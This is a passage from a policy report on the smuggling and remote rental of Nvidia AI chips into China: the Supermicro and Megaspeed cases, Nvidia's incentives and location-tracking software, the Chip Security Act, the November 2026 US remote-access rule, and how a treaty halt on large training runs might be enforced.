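| Value of Supermicro servers that reached China | Approximate H100e | Compared with the ten smaller cases together |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million, as specifically alleged | 29,000 | About equal |
| $1.25 billion, half of the orders | 70,000 | 2.5 times |
| $2.5 billion, all of the orders | 141,000 | 5 times |

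These estimates use Epoch AI's average mix of chips for the whole scheme. The list leaves out Earthmade, which could add as many as 8,500 H100e to the smaller cases. With it included, the $510 million shipments alone would fall slightly short of the small traders' total. But if prosecutors are right that most of the servers went to China, a handful of insiders and brokers moved at least about twice as much as all the known small traders.

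Investigators may be better at finding large schemes, in which case the known cases make the trade look more concentrated than it is. The FBI is unlikely to notice a student with six chips. But many small sellers in China could be getting their stock from a few large schemes, so the number of shops in Shenzhen reveals little about how many smugglers supply them. Epoch AI notes that Supermicro servers came up repeatedly in a 2025 Financial Times investigation of the Chinese black market, though nobody knows how many of them had passed through Company-1.

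If a few breaches do supply most of the market, its size will be very hard to predict. It would take about 80 traders like Hsu to match the whole Supermicro order. A government could shut down dozens of shell companies and still see the total rise because of one manager at a server maker. But concentration also helps enforcers, who can watch a few manufacturers much more closely than thousands of possible buyers.

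Large schemes also leave more evidence. Company-1's growing orders made Supermicro's compliance staff suspicious, and its payments passed through banks in New York. The defendants allegedly discussed quantities and destinations in encrypted messages that prosecutors describe in court papers. When the charges became public, Nvidia told AP that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The Manhattan prosecutors praised their colleagues for stopping the scheme swiftly.

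The dates make the enforcement look less swift. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun almost two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began, and about ten months after the $510 million worth of servers went to China. Epoch AI says there was a long gap between a BIS hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. Neither of the Justice Department's two announcements mentions recovering any of the servers. Epoch AI points out that catching a smuggler can expose his earlier deals. Exposing them is easier than intercepting the chips, however, and other large schemes may have gone undetected.

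Late detection would harm a global halt more than it harms export controls. A late arrest still helps export controls, because it ends one source of supply and may deter other insiders. Under a halt, the arrest could come long after a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e had finished a forbidden twelve-day training run. The $510 million worth of servers would be enough for 29 such clusters.

A treaty body with the power to stop shipments on suspicion could act sooner than prosecutors. Criminal cases are slow partly because prosecutors must gather enough evidence to convict, and Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years. Under the transfer approvals in MIRI's draft, inspectors could refuse a delivery to a buyer like Company-1 until they had seen its data centre running.

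## Megaspeed and Nvidia's incentive to police its customers

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power, is second on Epoch AI's list of known cases. Prosecutors haven't charged it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has publicly found that it broke the rules, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). Nvidia sent its own staff to look for the chips Megaspeed had bought, so the case is good evidence of how willing and able a chip designer is to police its customers.

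### The 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Tom's Hardware. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Thairath reports that Bloomberg took those figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, and that more than half of the chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100. But Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

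The gap of 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion, doesn't prove smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. Americans who visited a Malaysian technology park found Megaspeed's orders still in boxes, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The two counts may also come from different dates, in which case Nvidia's count would leave out any chips that arrived after its visits. The import figure also combines two countries' records, so it could count chips twice if they went from Malaysia to Indonesia.

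Still, the 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are more than a third of everything Megaspeed imported, enough to fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. The number diverted could be even higher, since a chip that Nvidia catalogued one month could have left the next. Epoch AI lists all 50,000 as possible diversions, but its model allows that none of them reached China. Without these chips, the known cases would total about 171,000 H100e instead of 282,000.

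Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. In December 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China, according to Crypto News Navigator. C4ADS later traced a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Both statements could be true, because a company's registered shareholders may hold their shares for someone else. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, exporters would have needed a licence to supply it even in Malaysia.

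### Investigations in four countries

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said a tip-off had prompted the inquiry and that the United States had made no request.

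Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police can't charge someone merely for sending Nvidia chips to China, but they can charge people with fraud for lying to a supplier about who will use the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports such charges against four people and four companies. Three executives of the Aperia Group allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Epoch AI attributes about 10,000 H100s to the Aperia case and 5,600 to Li's, but the charges are unproven.

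This kind of prosecution depends on suppliers asking who will use the servers. If a supplier never asks, the buyer has no need to lie, and Singapore's police may have no fraud to charge.

American agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed together on June 24, 2025. Singapore's authorities only then learned that the United States was interested in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). The US Commerce Department had opened an investigation in 2024, so the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for about four months.

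Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed who is no relation to Jensen Huang, and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

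Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. A senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times anonymously that they found server racks that appeared unused and no GPUs (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official said that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. Moving that much hardware by private jet would have taken a great many flights. The claim also comes from a single source, and it is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued if most of those were in Malaysia, where Nvidia's teams made their visits.

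Malaysia is also investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had not yet received evidence that any data-centre tenant had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and wanted to see the shipping manifests.

The Justice Department leads the US criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the department announced no charges when it and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the case in November 2026. About a week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to it without a licence, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

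### What Nvidia gains from a diverted chip

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found no evidence of diversion, but that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them inspect some of the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then halted shipments, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*.

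Nvidia deserves some credit for acting before the government did. But it didn't act until a month after Commerce Department investigators had asked for its sales records, and by then Megaspeed had presumably bought most of its chips. The ban may not have stopped other sellers from supplying Megaspeed. NDTV reports that Reuters reviewed shipping records of Nvidia hardware imported by Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, some of it from a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte.

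Nvidia is paid its ordinary price for a chip that is later diverted. It sells mostly to distributors and server makers, and it books the sale as lawful. If the chip then goes to Shenzhen, smugglers and brokers take the markup, so Nvidia gains nothing from high black-market prices. It may, however, gain from the extra orders.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. At $31,000 each, roughly the average price in the Supermicro case, buyers would have paid about $14.5 billion, some of which went to server makers. The smuggled chips had about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If all Nvidia chips together supplied 60 to 90 percent of the world's total, the smuggled ones would account for 3 to 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power, and probably a similar share of its AI chip revenue. Across Epoch AI's range, that share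 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 12 percent.

Nvidia wouldn't necessarily lose that revenue if smuggling stopped. When it can sell every chip it makes, a chip it refuses to sell to Megaspeed goes to another customer. Diversion adds to its profits mainly when chips are plentiful, or when Chinese demand pushes up the price for everyone. Nvidia may also benefit in the longer term, because Chinese developers who work on smuggled Nvidia chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's.

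The legal risk is small by comparison, because a seller generally has to know about the diversion to be liable. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* explains that export law treats wilful avoidance as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to look. But wilful avoidance is hard to prove when the smuggler bought the chips from a distributor that bought them from a server maker.

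A simple calculation shows how much the knowledge requirement matters. A seller that cares only about money will refuse a suspicious order if

(chance of detection) × (chance of proving knowledge) × (penalty per chip) > (profit per chip)

Suppose the seller makes $20,000 per chip and the authorities detect a quarter of diversions, which is Epoch AI's median guess. If they can prove the seller's knowledge in one of every 20 detected cases, the penalty has to exceed $1.6 million per chip to deter the seller. If they don't have to prove knowledge, the threshold falls to $80,000. And if the seller has another customer waiting, it gains almost nothing by taking the suspicious order, so even a small penalty would deter it.

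People inside a company may have motives that differ from the company's, as the Taiwanese charges against an Nvidia manager suggest.

### Nvidia's defence and its change of position

Nvidia says it has complied with export law and denies selling restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Jensen Huang told senators that the chips reach China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia also refuses to service smuggled systems.

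The supply chain is hard to follow. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of the revenue Nvidia reported in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the vast majority go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. That pattern is compatible with lawful trade, and it means nobody can find smuggled chips just by looking at where Nvidia sends its invoices.

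Nvidia also argues that tighter controls would damage lawful business and help its competitors. Keeping it out of China would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips, and American companies would lose revenue that pays for research. This argument is about how strict the rules should be. It gives little reason to avoid checking whether customers obey the existing ones, although checks cost money and may put off honest buyers.

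In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed and did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. In the autumn of 2026 Huang was still calling the company's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal". He said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

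On December 1, after nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, he publicly told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* (2026). He still said that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed.

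The testimony is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim. Nvidia can't have counted every chip if Megaspeed kept it from opening some of the boxes, and Nvidia had known about those boxes for more than a year. The concession about smuggling in general added little to what prosecutors had already alleged, but it left Nvidia much less able to argue against new controls by denying the problem.

It's also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for checking. Lawmakers said Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't in charge of it. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas in its smuggling investigations but doesn't view it as a target (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, KIOS, 2026).

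### How location checking works

Nvidia's main technical measure against smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators install on their servers. It reads data such as each chip's temperature, power use and location and sends it to an online service run by Nvidia. The company presented the program mainly as a tool for managing equipment and made it generally available in May 2026.

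One way to estimate a chip's location is to time its replies to Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × (round-trip time in milliseconds)

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

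An operator could still cheat by having a different computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. To prevent this, newer chips support attestation, which uses cryptography to prove that a chip is genuine. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but can only monitor the older H100 and H200. The article doesn't list the A100 among the supported chips.

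The software works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it would have revealed nothing about the boxes that Megaspeed kept closed. A smuggler can also delete it. When Nvidia introduced the software, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to work as a serious anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia can't use it to switch a chip off either. The company says that its chips have no remote shutdown mechanism, partly to answer fears of hidden backdoors, which Chinese regulators have raised.

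Nvidia has begun to make the program compulsory. In early November 2026 it required new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to join, and on November 30 it extended the requirement to all foreign neoclouds, which are companies like Megaspeed that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also promised physical inspections after delivery. But it hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or said when the requirement takes effect.

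Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Even if it covered every chip, it wouldn't show who was using them, which is the concern behind the new American rule on remote access.

A chip that stops reporting may be more useful to enforcement than one that reports from Shenzhen, since few smugglers would leave the software running. But chips also stop reporting because of repairs, power cuts and network faults. So somebody has to visit and check, with the power to stop further sales if the owner won't cooperate.

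### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give such checks a legal basis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

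Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The bill doesn't require electronic tracking, contrary to much of the coverage. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she quotes the bill's text.

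She worries most that periodic audits needn't be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case are evidence for this. She also objects to the deadlines. An earlier version of the Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the mechanism. More advanced safeguards would be optional, and under the committee's version they might not arrive until about four years after the Act passed.

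The reporting rule may be the bill's most useful part. Companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still couldn't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip hadn't been diverted. But the requirement wouldn't apply to chips that were already abroad and stayed where they were, and chips already in China would be beyond its reach.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that its requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review story summarised by Newsroom America. If that is right, Nvidia's incentives were a bigger obstacle than the technology. Nvidia announced compulsory tracking the day before Huang was due to testify.

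### The vendor's incentives under a global ban

A full ban would make every sale of AI chips illegal, so nobody could book a diverted chip as an ordinary sale, and no seller could plead ignorance of the buyer's plans. But governments would lose much of their influence over Nvidia, which cooperates today largely because it wants to keep selling. With no AI chips to sell, it would have little commercial reason to pay for inspections or keep its location service running. Governments would need to take over its sales records quickly, before the staff who understood them left, and secure any unsold stock, which would become more valuable to smugglers.

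Under a monitored-use halt, Nvidia could keep selling to approved buyers, and inspectors could threaten to revoke that permission. Nvidia's incentive to police its customers would also depend on how many chips the approved buyers wanted. If a treaty capped production below their demand, Nvidia could sell its whole allowance legally and would gain nothing from selling to suspicious customers. But a ban on large training runs might greatly reduce demand for new chips. Nvidia could then have spare factory capacity, and it would be more tempted than it is today to sell to a customer who kept ordering 15 chips at a time.

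Nvidia and its distributors would be much better placed than governments to notice repeated orders just under MIRI's 16-chip threshold, if they had a reason to look.

Governments could create that reason by taking a deposit on every chip and returning it when inspectors found the chip in a declared facility. The vendor would lose the deposit whenever a chip was missing, so nobody would have to catch the smuggler or prove what the vendor knew. In the earlier example, the deposit would only have to exceed the $20,000 profit, while a penalty that required proof of knowledge would have to be $1.6 million. Inspectors would still have to watch for dummies, and buyers would probably pay part of the cost through higher prices. If Nvidia had paid a $20,000 deposit on each of Megaspeed's chips, it would have lost $1 billion on the 50,000 it didn't find, unless it could locate them.

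## Renting restricted chips in data centres outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. The chips stayed in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia, and the company's engineers used them over the internet. Some of these rental deals were about as large as the biggest smuggling cases.

### Why rental appeared lawful

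American export rules mostly govern where chips go. In October 2023, BIS restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore couldn't freely buy H100s for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, it was unclear under the rule whether a Malaysian company that bought H100s and rented them to ByteDance was buying them "for" ByteDance. The industry generally assumed it wasn't. In 2025 BIS said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that might have limited such services.

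In a rental deal, the owner of the chips still couldn't have a Chinese parent company, and the chips had to stay outside China. A customer on a US blacklist would have raised a red flag, but ByteDance wasn't on one, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia also vetted its cloud partners before supplying them. An Nvidia spokesman said the rules allowed such clouds "by design", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

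BIS now says that many of these deals always needed a licence. It reads the 2023 wording as covering any chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and any data centre where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS has advised companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable. If BIS is right, some of the arrangements below were violations from the start.

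### INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Only the chips' computing power reached China, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the chips themselves as having made their way there.

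In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to install 500 racks in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 B200 chips and costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had been renting H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani said that it followed all the export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them.

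Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so the plan would have made its holdings about 25 times larger. It wasn't clear who was paying. Under its reading of the 2023 rule, BIS could treat ByteDance as an indirect purchaser of the chips if ByteDance had supplied the money.

Chinese companies also rented chips in Europe. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, and Nscale, a British cloud company with a data centre in Norway. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for an American stock listing didn't mention ByteDance directly. According to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the Financial Times reported on December 1, 2026 that Nscale had about $3 billion in deals with Chinese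 customers and that Tencent, another Chinese technology group, would use 6,000 of Nscale's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

The table converts these deals into H100-equivalents using the TPP ratings in *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Its last column compares each deal with the 12 million TPP at which the new American rule requires a licence.

| Customer and location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the new US threshold |
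|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Over 4,500 | 6 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 B200s | 5,200 | 7 |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s (planned) | 20,500 | 27 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s (planned) | 82,000 | 108 |

The Malaysian plan alone was for almost three times as much computing power as the ten smaller smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list.

### Chinese-owned sellers in California

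Some of this market's suppliers were US-based companies with Chinese owners. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two that Nvidia lists as partners. One was Aivres, the supplier in the INF Tech deal. It used the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until the US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself isn't on the blacklist. Accounts of its ownership differ slightly, and PC Gamer says Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent company.

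Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of hardware to Southeast Asian buyers from April 2024 to February 2026, CBS News reports, citing a New York Times analysis of trade records. About $3 billion of that was for computers with Blackwell chips. The buyers were Aolani and Megaspeed, which provided cloud services to ByteDance and Alibaba. Given how little hardware Aolani said it had in March 2026, most of the hardware presumably went to Megaspeed, the company with the missing chips.

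The other company, RiCloud AI of San Jose, became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of being incorporated. Its parent company is based in Shenzhen. In 2026 RiCloud made a $120 million deal to lease 300 B300 servers to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The Taiwanese company had recently announced a move into data centres, and the chairman of RiCloud's parent had also become its chairman. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

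At eight chips per server, the lease covers 2,400 chips. The whisky company would presumably rent them out again, putting the final user three steps away from Nvidia, whose accounts would still show an American sale.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so

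12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

758 ÷ 16 ≈ 47

The American threshold of 758 H100s is about 47 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At $30,000 each, that many H100s would cost about $23 million.

BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean firm rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier needs a licence once the total passes the threshold. An operator that bought its chips for other purposes and later begins serving Chinese customers above that level also needs a licence.

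Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling. This partly fixes the weakness that made Nvidia's legal risk so small in the Megaspeed case, because a seller that gets no answer can't defend itself by saying it didn't know.

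Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to the covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define that phrase. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is also unclear which existing deals qualify for the 90 days. Operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions", a serious threat mainly to companies that want next year's chips.

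Commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed, can be exempt. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, the supplier must file a report with BIS, and the system can't generate text, images, audio, video or software. TikTok's feed might well qualify. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and BIS could hardly tell which they were doing from a report, so it would need to see what they were running.

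Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how many are shipped or who rents them. BIS will decide each application individually and consider how well the country enforces its own controls. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it sent, to whom and for which end users.

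According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), a company qualifies for that exemption if it has either an American headquarters or an American parent. RiCloud would seem to qualify through its San Jose office, even though its parent is in Shenzhen. The older rule on companies with Chinese parents would still apply to RiCloud, because the exemption doesn't displace other controls. Still, the exemption leaves an odd gap in a rule about hidden Chinese customers.

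The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on companies whose designs they manufacture.

Even if everyone obeys the rule, Chinese companies can still rent some chips. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, as long as it used less than half of each data centre. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 700 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about 50 days. These limits could slow a frontier developer, but a smaller company such as INF Tech might manage within them.

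### How the transit countries responded

Malaysia had its own controls before the American rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for every high-performance American AI chip that enters, leaves or passes through the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* says this effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls. That is true for smuggling, because Malaysian officials can now stop an unapproved shipment to China under their own law. But the permits control only the movement of chips, so they did not stop ByteDance from using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

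After the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with it. He also wanted the United States to clarify the restrictions on serving third parties, and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had done so, according to Head Topics. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two would be useful, because a company that imports 10,000 chips but uses very little electricity probably isn't running them.

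Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials with checks and said that his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips. He expected the country to lose some trade in chips that are only booked through Singapore, but thought it could manage the loss. The Straits Times reported that Indonesia's police had already searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary on behalf of the FBI.

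These governments have strong reasons to cooperate. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and much of it depends on access to American chips. The US Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion. But the same investment gives Malaysia a reason not to investigate its data centres' tenants too closely. A government that finds illegal customers may lose the revenue they bring and give Washington grounds for refusing the next licence.

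### Whether rental held smuggling down

For many Chinese companies, renting was better than buying from a smuggler. A customer in Shenzhen typically pays 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips and gets no support from Nvidia. A company renting from Aolani could use chips that Nvidia had supplied openly, apparently without breaking any law. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* asks why anyone would divert chips when they could sell the computing power legally. On this view, legal rental reduced the demand for smuggled chips, and ending it will push some customers towards smugglers.

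But smuggling flourished while renting was still allowed. Company-1 was buying $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, while Aolani and others were renting out chips. In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Blackwells smuggled from data centres in Southeast Asia. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. The article appeared nine days after the new rule took effect, so the firms had almost certainly obtained the chips before then.

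Some customers who bought smuggled chips instead of renting may have wanted to keep their work secret or their data inside China. Others may have feared that Washington would cut off their access to rented chips, as it now has with the new rule. If so, rental and smuggling served partly different customers, and rental reduced smuggling but did not come close to replacing it.

A large amount of demand could shift to smuggled chips. If customers used them to replace a third of the computing power in the planned Malaysian cluster, they would need about as many H100e as the ten smaller cases on Epoch AI's list supplied together. But not all customers will turn to smugglers, because they can also buy weaker chips legally, rent below the threshold or apply for a licence.

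This shift will be hard to measure, because the rule closes off rental and restricts the smugglers' supply at the same time. A pass-through company in Thailand now needs a licence for its servers, so the number of smuggled chips could fall even as more people try to buy them. Resale prices in China would be more informative. If they rose well above twice the manufacturer's price while the number of smuggled chips fell or stayed level, the simplest explanation would be that smugglers were getting fewer chips than customers wanted. But higher prices alone wouldn't show how much of the change came from former renters.

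The rule could also give smugglers a new source of chips. An operator in Malaysia that loses its Chinese customers in February 2027 could be left with thousands of chips and large debts. It might find other tenants or sell the chips to a broker. The chips DeepSeek reportedly used came from data centres in the region, so smugglers have probably obtained chips this way before. Malaysia's export permits and disclosure rules will matter most if operators try to sell their chips.

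The early evidence is mostly about supply. A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). The report about Tencent's plans in Indonesia came five days later, which suggests that Chinese companies still hoped to rent chips. Neither report shows whether these companies are turning to smugglers. Existing customers may not lose their access until February, so a shift to smuggling could easily take until mid-2027 to appear.

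### Rental under a global halt

The American rule depends on Nvidia's distributor asking the data centre who its customers are, and on the data centre asking those customers who owns them. BIS may eventually see the answers, but nobody has to check what the chips are doing. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any data centre with more than 16 H100e would itself be monitored. Inspectors would look at the size and purpose of each job, and the customer's nationality would hardly matter. They could also check whether chips reserved for ranking videos were really being used for that.

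The American threshold would be far too high for enforcing a halt. A rented cluster of 758 H100s is tolerable under export controls, but it could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days.

Rental could make a monitored-use halt easier to enforce. A Chinese hospital or bank that wanted to run an existing model could rent approved chips in any member country, so it would not need smuggled ones. Inspectors could also watch a few large data centres with many tenants more easily than thousands of small private clusters. A full chip ban would remove this legal option along with all the others.

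A tenant could still try to disguise a prohibited training run as ordinary work, perhaps by splitting it into small pieces across several data centres. The draft treaty counts chips that work on the same job as one group wherever they are, but inspectors would have to compare records from different countries to detect a split run. Every country with large data centres would also have to take part. If one stayed out and kept its chips running, its data centres could rent them to anyone, much as data centres in Malaysia rented chips to ByteDance.

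## Foundry and memory diversion behind Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, the Chinese technology group that designs the Ascend AI chips, got much of its foreign computing power by obtaining chip parts rather than by smuggling or renting finished chips. It allegedly received more than two million processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another Chinese company, and it stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale. Together these parts could have supplied as much computing power as several years of smuggling. No court has ruled on the TSMC case, and the quantities come from unnamed officials and industry analysts.

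### The parts of an AI chip

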